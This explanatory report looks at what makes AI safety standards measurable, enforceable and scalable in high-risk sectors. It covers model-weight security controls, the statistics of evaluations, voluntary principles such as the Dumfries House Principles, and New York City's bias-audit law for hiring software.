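# What makes AI safety standards work in high-risk sectors: measurability, enforceability and scale

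## What makes a safety rule for AI operational

AI safety standards are the documents and legal rules that set out what an AI system, or the organisation behind it, must do before people rely on it. They matter most in medicine, transport, finance, employment and other sectors where an error can injure someone or put them out of work. *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026), which draws on an analysis of more than 500 AI standards, lists vague guidance and weak enforceability among the field's main problems.

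A principle is a broad goal, such as "AI should be safe", that doesn't specify what anyone must do. (Legal theorists call this a "standard", but it is different from a technical standard.) A rule is specific enough that two informed people would usually agree whether a firm had met it. A technical standard is a published document of requirements and test methods, usually from a standards body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and is voluntary unless a law makes it mandatory. A requirement is operational when it specifies who must do what, how someone checks it and what happens if they fail.

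### Rewriting a vague duty

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses a duty to "adequately protect" a model's weights as its example of wording that standards should avoid. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model and can strip out its safeguards. The paper recommends that standards instead name technical controls with measurable properties. For monitoring systems, that means stating how quickly an alarm must go off, how many false alarms are tolerable and how much of the system the monitoring covers.

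An operational rule needs more than a named control. One control listed by RAND, a US research organisation, is for firms to encrypt model weights and restrict access to authorised personnel. This is clearer than "adequately protect", but it doesn't specify a measure, a threshold or an inspector. The table below adds these one at a time, using illustrative figures.

| Element added | What the duty now states |
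|---|---|
| Starting point | Adequately protect the model's weights. |
| Responsible party | The company that trains the model must protect its weights, including on rented servers. |
| Control | It must keep the weights in an isolated network zone and limit the data that can leave. |
| Measure | The limit applies to all outbound data, in bytes per second, at the zone's boundary. |
| Threshold | At the permitted rate, copying out the full weights must take at least one year. |
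| Evidence | The company must keep tamper-evident traffic logs and stage an attempt to smuggle data out every three months. |
| Inspector | An independent inspector may read the logs at any time and repeat the test without notice. |
| Sanction | The company has two weeks to fix a failure. After that the regulator fines it daily and may order it to shut the model down. |

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out requirements for the highest of the five security levels defined in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a RAND report. This level is meant to withstand the world's most capable state attackers. One of the draft's controls is hardware that caps the rate at which data can leave the zone that holds the weights, so a thief who has beaten every other defence still cannot get the weights out quickly enough for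 them to be useful.

The draft ties the cap to the size of the model and gives no universal figure. If the weights take up one terabyte (10¹² bytes), dividing that by the roughly 31.5 million seconds in a year gives a cap of about 32 kilobytes per second. That allows something like 8,000 tokens (word fragments) of text a second, which might suit an internal research team but not a public chatbot with millions of users. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary.

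The evidence row sets a test interval, which official texts often leave open. The draft builds on a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The catalogue calls for tests, at an "organization-defined frequency", of whether data can be smuggled out. Until someone sets that frequency, a firm can test once a decade and still report compliance.

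Gekker and colleagues point to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as an example for the inspector, since it posts at least two inspectors full-time at every operating reactor site. They also suggest repair deadlines, such as two weeks for urgent faults and four weeks for high-priority ones. They accept that enforcing these deadlines depends on company policy or regulation, so the last row needs a regulator.

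### Measurability, enforceability and scale

Measurability is the degree to which a test or record can establish whether a firm complied, with independent parties getting similar results when they repeat it. The measure must be valid, meaning that it tracks the harm. Outbound bytes per second, for example, is a good measure of theft over a network but does not detect an employee walking out with a drive. The measure must also be repeatable, as this one is if two inspectors reading the same logs reach the same figure.

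The threshold also needs a justification. A threshold of one year is only as good as the guess about how long stolen weights stay valuable. The right level depends on how the system is used. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that 90% accuracy may be adequate for an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks using software tools) if a person checks its work but not otherwise.

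Firms and regulators cannot assume that security assessors agree with one another, that their methods find real weaknesses, or that organisations that score well later have fewer incidents. Gekker and colleagues call for studies of all three.

An enforceable rule needs a binding duty, an authority that can see the evidence and has the staff to judge it, and a consequence for breach. A rule can have some of these and lack others. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares seven countries and the European Union, and records legal force separately from clarity and resources because voluntary guidance can describe a practice in more detail than a statute does and still carry no penalty. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 is a statute, but it sets no penalties for private firms and relies instead on guidance, requests for information and public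 disclosure.

Access to evidence is often a weak point. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models and found that six have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or competitive use in ways that may discourage outside testing. Assessors are also scarce, and Gekker and colleagues regard training more of them as a precondition for AI security audits. Several of the researchers work for a firm that sells such assessments, as their paper discloses, but the shortage is hard to dispute.

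A rule scales if it can cover many systems, firms and sectors, and keep working when those systems are updated, at a cost that regulators and firms can bear. Regulators can afford resident inspectors at a few dozen reactor sites, but no regulator could post two at every hospital and employer that uses AI.

One common approach is to combine a horizontal standard, which covers AI in every sector, with sector profiles that add each sector's measures and thresholds. NIST (2026) is doing something similar by type of technology, using its existing catalogue of security controls to draft a separate "overlay" for each kind of AI. Organisations can combine these overlays. For testing, NIST (2026) has proposed an adaptable framework called TEVV-Athlon, because requirements and evaluation methods vary widely between applications. The burden still grows as standards accumulate, and Schiff cites a count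 of more than 250 technical standards involved in the design of a single laptop.

### Performance, process and design requirements

A safety rule can set a performance, process or design requirement, and the draft standard for model weights has an example of each. The cap on outbound data is a performance requirement because it sets a result that the system must achieve. The duty to run smuggling tests is a process requirement because it governs what the organisation does. The draft also calls for at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, on every link between facilities, so that a flaw in one supplier's product does not expose the traffic. This is a design requirement because it specifies how to build the system.

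Each type has a weakness. Schiff observes that performance requirements let firms choose their own solutions but can be hard to audit and open to gaming. Process requirements are easier to verify, but a firm can satisfy them with paperwork that changes nothing. Design requirements are often the easiest to inspect, but they become outdated as the technology changes. Most standards mix the types. Schiff also notes that the standards closest to performance requirements for AI, such as ISO's documents on robustness and bias, often don't set a numerical threshold.

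### Why AI is hard to measure

AI systems often give different answers when tested twice on the same task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring "outcome consistency", meaning whether an agent reliably succeeds or reliably fails when it repeats a task. The paper covers 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and more than 500 runs of benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks).

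A single accuracy figure doesn't show how consistent an agent is. Two agents can each succeed 70% of the time but fail in different ways. One always completes the same seven tasks out of ten and always fails the rest, so its owner can avoid assigning it those three. The other has a 70% chance of success on every attempt at every task. Its chance of completing a given task five times in a row is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, and nobody can predict which attempts will fail. Princeton University researchers found that accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability improved only marginally.

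Behaviour also depends on the setting. The same researchers found that agents often handled real technical faults, such as a timed-out connection, but then failed because someone had worded an instruction differently. Data can also cause problems. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026), which covers large language models (LLMs), distinguishes data drift, where the inputs change over time, from concept drift, where the right answer to a given input changes. Either can affect a hospital model even if nobody changes its code.

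A provider can also change a model after approval by retraining it, rewriting its standing instructions, altering a safety filter or routing requests to a different version. Abraham and Bucknall found that all nine companies in their sample offer dated or versioned model names, but that none publishes enough for an outsider to confirm that the model on sale is the one in the safety evaluation. Many customers use a general name that points to whichever version is current. For example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek has used the name "deepseek-chat" for several underlying versions since May 2024.

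One partial remedy is to rerun a fixed set of requests after every update. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, defines a drift statistic for this purpose:

D = Pr[ gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x) ]

Here x is a request, and gₜ(x) is the type of action that version t takes on it, such as answering, declining or passing the case to a person. If 30 of 1,000 requests get a different type of action after an update, D is 3%. These changes are not necessarily failures, since some may be improvements, but an inspector can use the comparison to find the 30 cases to read. D misses important changes within the same type of action. For example, if a medical assistant gave the right dose before the update and gives the wrong one afterwards, D does not count the change because the assistant answered both times.

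### How many tests are enough

Suppose a rule requires a diagnostic system to get at least 90% of cases right, and the system gets 90 out of 100. Those 100 cases are a sample, and another 100 would probably give a slightly different count. The standard error describes the size of that variation. *Can LLMs reason over extended multilingual contexts?* (2025) uses the usual formula, in which p is the pass rate and n the number of tests:

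SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured rate. If testers repeated the whole test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the system's true rate.

| Result | Standard error | 95% interval, simple method | 95% interval, Wilson method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 3.0 points | 84 to 96% | 83 to 94% |
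| 900 of 1,000 | 0.9 points | 88 to 92% | 88 to 92% |

The simple method relies on the central limit theorem (CLT) to assume that results follow a bell curve, which is risky for small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against it for fewer than a few hundred data points. The Wilson method, which *CogniLoad* (2025) uses for its error bars, works better for small samples. At 100 tests it gives a lower interval than the simple method, but by 1,000 tests the two intervals are nearly the same.

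A system whose true rate is only 85% has about a one in ten chance of scoring 90 or more on 100 cases, but less than a one in 100,000 chance of scoring 900 or more on 1,000 cases. An operational rule therefore has to fix the number of tests and state whether the threshold applies to the measured rate or to the bottom of the confidence interval. If it applies to the bottom of the interval, which is stricter, a score of 90 out of 100 demonstrates a rate of only about 84%.

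These calculations assume that the tests are independent, but AI tests often are not. For example, a developer may reach 1,000 tests by asking 100 questions ten times each. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing test results, cites work showing that the standard error can more than triple once such repeats are taken into account. Tripling the error in the second row of the table would widen the interval to roughly 84 to 96%, about the same as for 100 independent tests.

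A further choice is what the test result should describe. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) separates accuracy on the exact questions in a test from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second has wider uncertainty intervals because the test questions are only a sample of that population, so two models can differ clearly on the first measure but not on the second. A safety regulator will nearly always want the second, since patients' questions will differ from those in the benchmark. Failures that happen once in a million uses require other methods, which the rules for automated driving introduce.

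NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 request for comments, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

### When firms optimise for the measure

A sound measure can lose its value after a regulator adopts it, because firms then have a reason to improve the number in whatever way is cheapest. Economists call this Goodhart's law. Gekker and colleagues expect it in AI security, where organisations may improve auditable metrics without improving their defences.

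Some of the routes are simple. A developer can train a model on the test questions, either on purpose or because the questions were on the internet and ended up in the training data. It can also retest with fresh samples and report only the best result. The system above, with its true rate of 85%, has a one in ten chance of passing a single test but about a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten tries. The draft standard also allows larger transfers on encrypted physical drives, so a firm could meet the cap on outbound data by moving its traffic onto drives, which the cap does not cover.

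Regulators can slow the decay of a measure by counting every attempt, changing the questions, inspecting without notice and watching the routes it doesn't cover. They can also keep the test secret. NIST began an evaluation programme in July 2026 that withholds its test data from developers, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. But a firm that fails a hidden test has less information to help it fix the fault or contest the result.

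### How voluntary standards gain force

A technical standard can start as advice and become close to compulsory. A legislature may cite it, which Schiff notes can make a voluntary standard mandatory in practice. In the European Union, a firm that follows certain standards is presumed to meet the law. A buyer may also write a standard into a contract. Governments are large buyers, and Prabhakar and colleagues point out that procurement rules can make a standard a condition of selling to the state. When someone sues over an injury, a judge may treat a published standard as evidence of what reasonable care required.

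Insurers can act as private enforcers. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, propose that insurers look at which standards a customer has passed an audit against, and possibly refuse cover to firms that fall short. Insurers pay when things go wrong, so they have a reason to check, and they can raise premiums without waiting for a regulator. There is a precedent in electricity, where insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the hazards of the new technology, and it went on to write safety standards.

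It is less clear that insurers can do this for AI today. They normally set prices from records of past losses, and Trout and colleagues argue that AI changes too fast for such records to stay useful. They propose that insurers use performance tests instead, which brings back all the measurement problems above. Most AI risk currently falls under general policies that don't mention it and whose premiums don't account for it. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI altogether, and an insurer that offers no cover can't influence how a firm behaves. The paper's lead author works for a company in the AI insurance business, so its claim that billions of dollars of cover is achievable by 2030 should be treated with some caution.

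### Three questions for every case

The eight cases that follow run from voluntary principles to binding technical rules. The same questions apply to each:

- Can independent parties measure compliance and get similar results, with a measure that tracks the harm and a threshold that someone can justify?
- Can anyone enforce the rule, with a binding duty behind them, access to the evidence, the staff to examine it and a sanction that a firm would notice?
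- Can regulators and firms apply it at scale, across many systems and different uses and through constant updates, at a cost they can bear?

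## Voluntary AI principles and why critics find them insufficient

The Dumfries House Principles are ten broad statements about how companies and governments should build and use AI. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that runs discussions on international affairs, published them on 4 December 2026. They grew out of a private summit that King Charles held in September at Dumfries House, a Scottish estate. *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) lists the heads of Nvidia and Google DeepMind among the guests.

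The principles describe AI as an essential engine of human progress. They call for caution with the most advanced systems, human accountability where the stakes are highest, and fair sharing of AI's benefits and burdens. Under the principles, AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design", as worded in ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026).

It isn't entirely clear what the companies agreed to. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* cites a BBC report that Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signed the principles, but adds that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists people from these companies as contributors but names no signatories. The foundation says its aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory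 system". In The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind praises the initiative for looking "beyond regulation" to questions about values.

Such lists date back at least to May 2019, when the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted principles covering inclusive growth, human-centred values and fairness, transparency, safety and accountability. Other governments took up the same terms. In the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix* of international examples, Brazil's national AI strategy uses almost the same headings as the OECD, and New Zealand's list overlaps heavily. The Dumfries text adds education and fulfilling work but is no more specific than the earlier lists.

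### What would count as a breach

The table below gives a lenient and a strict reading of three of the principles. Both are illustrative and fit the published wording.

| Principle | Lenient reading | Strict reading | Who could detect a breach of the strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design | The developer tests its model and publishes a summary. | Outsiders can confirm that the model on sale is the one the developer tested. | Only the developer, unless it publishes more |
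| Humans stay accountable where the stakes are highest | A doctor approves every AI diagnosis. | The doctor has the time and information to overrule the AI, and a named person answers for errors. | An inspector with access to the hospital's records |
| Benefits and burdens should be shared fairly | The developer offers a free version. | People who lose their jobs to AI receive compensation. | Anyone, but no single company is responsible |

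All nine companies in Abraham and Bucknall's sample would fail the strict reading of "transparent", but any company that publishes a summary would pass the lenient one.

Accountability can also exist only on paper. A radiologist who has to approve 200 AI-read scans in an hour is formally in charge but has 18 seconds for each scan, which is hardly enough to catch a mistake.

The Ditchley Foundation has no inspectors and cannot fine anyone. A company that broke a principle would risk bad publicity and perhaps not being invited back to Buckingham Palace. Even the White House accord of 2026, which sets deadlines, has no known penalty for missing them, according to LaCasse.

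### The critics' argument

The best-known criticism is *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), by Brent Mittelstadt, a philosopher at the University of Oxford. By then, at least 84 initiatives had published AI principles, and reviewers had noticed that these resembled the four classic principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. The resemblance seemed encouraging because medicine had applied its principles successfully.

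Mittelstadt argues that ethical principles work in medicine because the profession supports them, and that AI development lacks four of these supports. Doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health and owe the patient a duty of loyalty, whereas a developer's first duty is usually to their employer. Medicine's long history as a profession has settled what good conduct looks like. Medicine also has proven methods for turning principles into practice, such as ethics committees. Finally, doctors who behave badly can lose their licence to practise, while software developers don't need a licence.

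Mittelstadt warns that without those supports, agreement on principles can hide deep political and moral disagreement. Fairness is an example. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 20 of the women are qualified. Software that selects exactly the qualified people is fair in the sense that it makes no errors for either group, but it selects men at two and a half times the rate of women, which is unfair in another common sense. To select both groups at the same rate, the software would have to reject some qualified men or accept some unqualified women. Two companies could therefore sign the same fairness principle and build software that applies conflicting definitions of it.

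Principles can also conflict, and most lists don't rank them. A developer with a promising but poorly understood medical model could cite "engine of human progress" as a reason to release it now, or caution at the frontier as a reason to wait. Publishing how a safeguard works makes a system more transparent but may help attackers get around the safeguard. Courts and doctors balance competing principles all the time, so conflict alone doesn't make principles unworkable. But courts and doctors have to give reasons, and people can appeal their decisions, while a company that applies voluntary principles usually balances them in private.

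A company's failure to comply with voluntary AI principles is very hard to show, because the principles come with neither an agreed meaning nor access to evidence. This also harms careful firms, which have no way to prove that they did better than others.

Competition makes matters worse. Suppose two firms each have to decide whether to delay a product for safety testing, with these illustrative profits:

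| | Firm B delays | Firm B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A delays** | A earns £40m, B earns £40m | A earns £10m, B earns £50m |
| **Firm A releases now** | A earns £50m, B earns £10m | A earns £20m, B earns £20m |

Each firm earns £10 million more by releasing now, whatever the other does, so both release and end up with £20 million instead of the £40 million they would have earned if both had delayed. A promise to delay doesn't change this, but an expected penalty of more than £10 million would. If a regulator catches one breach in five, the fine has to exceed £50 million, because the firm will multiply it by the chance of being caught.

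Real firms also care about their reputation, their staff and the risk of being sued, so the pressure is weaker than in the table. A hospital may prefer a supplier that tests carefully, if it can tell which suppliers do. The argument is strongest where buyers can't observe safety for themselves.

### Evidence on codes and commitments

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computing, changes decisions. The researchers gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short descriptions of dilemmas at work, on subjects such as user data, code quality and honesty towards customers. They told some participants to consider the code when answering, and observed no effect when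 they compared those answers with a control group's.

This result weakens the case that publishing a code improves behaviour by itself, but the experiment has limits. With 168 people in roughly equal groups, it could easily have missed a difference of less than about 0.4 standard deviations on a given question, so a small benefit is still possible. The vignettes measured what people said they would do rather than what they did. The experiment also did not test a code that an employer trains people in for years and enforces with dismissal.

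In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI developers, covering areas such as outside testing, information sharing and the security of model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the public disclosures of 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on these commitments. The average score was just over 50%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%.

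The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five averaged a little over 50%. The companies had publicly committed to protecting the weights, and they also have commercial reasons to do so.

The study scored disclosure, so a zero here doesn't prove that a company left its weights unprotected. A firm may have excellent security and say nothing about it. The scores also can't show what the commitments changed without a comparison to similar companies that made no promise, and some of the firms might have disclosed just as much anyway. The study does establish that two years after the pledges, the public couldn't tell whether most of the companies had kept one of the most important ones. It also shows that vague commitments can be scored, although the researchers had to write a rubric to supply the detail that the commitments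 left out.

### The work between a principle and a practice

Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the Dumfries principles and said it was now up to engineers to put them into practice. In remarks quoted by the Ditchley Foundation, he said this requires someone to be accountable at each stage of a system's life, from design to decommissioning. Engineers also have to test, verify and monitor the system as it changes, and be equipped to intervene when something goes wrong.

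Each item on that list takes substantial work to put into practice, and the word "accountable" doesn't settle the details. A hospital that buys software to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, has to decide who reviews missed cases, how many false alarms its nurses can cope with, and who may switch the software off overnight.

Advice on AI governance is plentiful. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, drew on more than 1,200 resources for one guide to the subject. Its report *Harmonizing AI Guidance* (2025) condensed more than 7,000 recommended practices from 52 documents into a single framework. Reading the original recommendations at one per minute would take about 117 hours, or three working weeks.

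Collections like these save firms a lot of searching and duplication, but they can't supply what the source documents lack. A recommendation to "monitor performance" still needs a measure and a threshold that suit the particular hospital or bank. A large developer can hire people to work these out, but a small clinic probably can't.

### The case for principles

Defenders of principles point out that specific rules also have serious faults. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, compare the two approaches using the example of driving. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is easy to check, while a duty to "drive at a reasonable speed" requires judgement in each case. But the speed limit permits driving at 70 in thick fog, which the broader duty would forbid.

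Rules for AI have the same problem, because they cover only the harms their drafters thought of. A hospital required to test its software for missed tumours would still comply if the software led doctors to order thousands of needless biopsies. A duty to keep patients safe would cover both harms. Rules for a new technology also need to be updated often, which legislatures are bad at, and a fixed list of safety measures gives firms little reason to invent better ones.

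Rules can also encourage box-ticking and gaming. Schuett and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company's diesel cars detected official tests and ran cleaner during them. But because the law set a numerical limit on emissions, researchers who measured the cars on ordinary roads could show that they exceeded it many times over. If the law had only required cars to be "reasonably clean", the company would have had much more room to argue that its cars complied.

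Nuclear power is a better example for defenders of principles. US regulators began with detailed requirements for reactors, but these failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and many people considered them too burdensome. From the 1990s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission moved towards a more principle-based regime. Schuett and colleagues note that, unlike AI regulators, nuclear regulators initially knew more than the industry did, because the US military had developed the technology. Regulators who write detailed rules for AI start with less knowledge, which makes mistakes more likely.

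Broad duties also have a long record in law. Courts have applied the duty to take reasonable care to cars, medicines and other products that nobody had imagined when judges first developed it. UK financial firms must show that fair treatment of customers is central to their business, and US bank supervisors have enforced broad guidance on models through regular examinations. Judges and legislatures can give force to voluntary principles, just as they can to technical standards. According to the Victorian Law Reform Commission, the principles in Brazil's AI bill of May 2023 include familiar ones such as transparency, but also "auditability" and "full reparation for damage", which point towards enforcement.

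Some of the claimed advantages don't depend on vagueness. Schuett and colleagues count crash testing as an example of principle-based regulation, because carmakers can choose how to protect the occupants. But US crash rules also set numerical limits on the forces on a test dummy's head and chest. These limits are performance requirements, and two inspectors would usually agree on whether a car met them. A regulator that knows which outcome to measure can therefore set a measurable standard and still leave firms free to innovate.

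### When it pays to write the rule in advance

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the Harvard economist and law professor Louis Kaplow set out a way to choose between the approaches. By "standards" he means principles. He distinguishes rules from principles by when someone works out what the law requires. Lawmakers do this before people act if they write a rule, while a principle leaves it to a court or regulator afterwards.

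Rules cost more to write, because lawmakers have to research the subject first. Principles cost more to use, because every firm has to pay for advice on what the principle means and every dispute requires a fresh judgement. The choice therefore depends heavily on how often the same situation comes up. In simplified form, a rule pays when:

n × s > R

Here R is the extra cost of writing a rule instead of a principle, s is the saving each time someone applies the rule, and n is the number of times people apply it before it goes out of date. Suppose a rule for hiring software costs an extra £2 million to develop and saves £15,000 in legal advice and inspection for each employer that uses the software. The rule pays for itself after 134 employers, or about 27 new employers a year if it lasts five years. If the technology changes so quickly that the rule lasts only one year, all 134 have to adopt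 the software in that year.

By this reasoning, screening job applicants is a good candidate for a rule because thousands of employers do it in similar ways, while a new capability that only three laboratories have is better suited to a principle.

Kaplow makes two further points that matter for AI. Firms are more likely to obey a law when they can find out cheaply what it requires. If advice on a principle is expensive, many will guess, and some will be wrong. Kaplow also distinguishes when a law's content is decided from how complex it is. Rules can contain exceptions, although their critics often compare a crude rule with a subtle principle. A speed limit, for example, can be lower in fog if somebody is willing to work out the numbers.

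The argument shows that a principle is not automatically cheaper than a rule, because the cost of working out its meaning moves to the firms and courts that apply it, which may have to pay it thousands of times. It does not show that either side is right in general. Its main weakness for AI is that it assumes lawmakers can find the right content for a rule if they spend enough. For some risks nobody yet knows which precautions work, so £2 million of research might produce a precise rule that protects no one.

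### Starting with principles and adding rules

Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments first require developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, to follow broad principles, such as keeping risks to an acceptable level. Regulators would closely watch how developers do this and quickly build their own expertise. As good practices emerge, regulators would replace more of the principles with rules.

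Policymakers would set the level of detail separately for each requirement. A government can already specify what kinds of information developers must report about their models. Controls on training data should stay broad for now, because researchers don't fully understand which data create which risks. To decide how detailed a requirement should be, policymakers would ask how well they understand the risk, whether they know what behaviour reduces it, how much legal certainty firms need, and how far the firms' interests match the public's.

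This is a defence of mandatory principles, which is quite different from a defence of the Dumfries kind. Under the proposal, regulators could investigate developers and would have discretion to correct bad practice. Developers might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough, before releasing it. Some regulators might work permanently in the developers' offices. The paper accepts that market incentives push developers to spend too little on safety, so it gives little reason to expect voluntary principles to be enough. On this point it largely agrees with Mittelstadt.

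The proposal rests on seven assumptions, and its authors say that a more rule-based approach might be better if some of them are wrong:

- The risks are poorly understood and change quickly.
- Many safety practices are still at an early stage.
- Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
- Regulators lack expertise and information.
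- Regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules.
- Developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

Several of these arguments look much weaker in high-risk sectors than at the frontier. Doctors have long measured how often scans miss tumours, and medical regulators employ people who can interpret the results. The firm that sells the scanning software may have 30 employees and no legal department, so uncertainty could hurt it far more than it hurts OpenAI. The paper limits its approach to frontier developers and recommends something less burdensome for the vast majority of AI systems. By its own criteria, a specific rule suits a well-understood risk with a known remedy.

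The assumption about judging practices is also questionable. A regulator may well be able to spot a poor safety case, since it is often easier to recognise good work than to write instructions for it. But two regulators without shared criteria may disagree about the same document, and a developer whose safety case is rejected will want to know what it should have done.

Developers that find broad principles convenient can always say that the science isn't ready for specific rules, and a regulator will struggle to contradict them because they hold most of the knowledge. A legislature could reduce this problem by setting a deadline for the regulator to either publish a specific rule or explain publicly why it still can't.

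## New York City's bias-audit law for hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 is far more specific than the Dumfries principles. Employers that use certain software to choose between job applicants must have an independent auditor calculate a specified number every year, and must publish it. The city council passed the law in 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. The law made New York the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024). The European Union's AI Act treats hiring as high-risk, and hiring suits a detailed rule by Kaplow's reasoning.

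### What employers have to do

The law covers "automated employment decision tools", which use machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to score, rank or classify people, and which "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The law applies to jobs based at an office in the city, even part-time, and to remote jobs associated with an office there. It covers promotion as well as hiring, and early screening as well as the final decision, but not software that looks for people who haven't yet applied.

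Most of the details below come from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) and its guidance for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The New York City Administrative Code sets the fines.

| Element | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Responsible party | The employer or employment agency, even if the software's vendor arranges the audit |
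| Measure | Selection or scoring rates, and impact ratios, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two |
| Threshold | None |
| Frequency | The latest audit must be no more than a year old while the tool is in use |
| Auditor | Anyone impartial who did not help make, sell or use the tool and has no job or financial interest with the employer or vendor |
| Publication | A summary on the employer's website, with the rates, ratios, number of applicants and source of the data |
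| Notice | Ten business days' warning to candidates who live in the city |
| Sanction | Up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, with each day of unlawful use counting separately |

The city does not approve or license auditors. The notice can be a general statement on the employer's website, and it must explain how to ask for a different selection process if one is available. The employer doesn't have to offer one, so an applicant who objects to the software may have to withdraw.

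### The impact ratio

The number that auditors calculate is the impact ratio:

Impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the software selects 60 men and 40 women for interviews. The selection rates are 30% and 20%, so the women's impact ratio is 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67. If the software gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and compares the share of each group that scored above it.

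Under a convention called the four-fifths rule, US agencies have generally regarded a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, has called this "merely a rule of thumb". A ratio of 0.67 would therefore be grounds for further inquiry, but not proof that the employer broke the law.

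Local Law 144 does not set a minimum passing ratio, such as 0.8. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.2 and keep using the software without violating the law. The department's guidance confirms that the law does not require any particular action in response to an audit. Other anti-discrimination laws still apply, but a different agency, the city's Commission on Human Rights, enforces the city-level ones.

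Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024 and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had earlier found that 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.8. The two results are compatible because an audit often contains dozens of ratios, and one below 0.8 is enough to include the audit in the 53%.

Although the formula looks simple, 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, which should be impossible because each group's rate is divided by the highest rate. The main cause was that auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

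### What the ratio misses

The ratio compares how often the software selects people from each group, but doesn't measure whether those people are qualified. Software that picked applicants at random would score close to 1.00. In the earlier example, where 50 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women were qualified, software that selected exactly the qualified people would score 0.40. That score could still reflect discrimination, perhaps in how the employer defines "qualified", but the ratio alone can't show whether it does.

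Auditors may use "test data" when an employer has too few real records, and the city has set no requirements for how they produce it. Gerchick and colleagues found audits that had used a random-number function to make up the applicants' scores, so those audits did not measure how the software treats real people.

Small groups are another difficulty. The table below gives approximate 95% confidence intervals for a ratio of 0.67 at three applicant pool sizes.

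| Applicants in each group | Selected | Impact ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 and 4 | 0.67 | 0.22 to 2.0 |
| 200 | 60 and 40 | 0.67 | 0.47 to 0.94 |
| 2,000 | 600 and 400 | 0.67 | 0.60 to 0.74 |

The whole interval falls below 0.8 only with 2,000 applicants in each group. The department allows test data when real data are too scarce for a "statistically significant" audit, but it has not defined that phrase. An example in its rule includes a group of four women, two of whom scored above the median, giving a ratio of 0.67. If a third had scored above the median, the ratio would have been 1.00.

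Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, although they must still report its size and selection rate. This avoids some meaningless figures, but it often leaves audits with no ratio for Native American or Pacific Islander applicants.

For software that scores applicants, the median may be the wrong cutoff for measuring bias. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The employer would publish a ratio of 1.00, even if it interviewed only the top 20 scorers and 16 of them were men. The selection rates would then be 16% for men and 4% for women, a ratio of 0.25.

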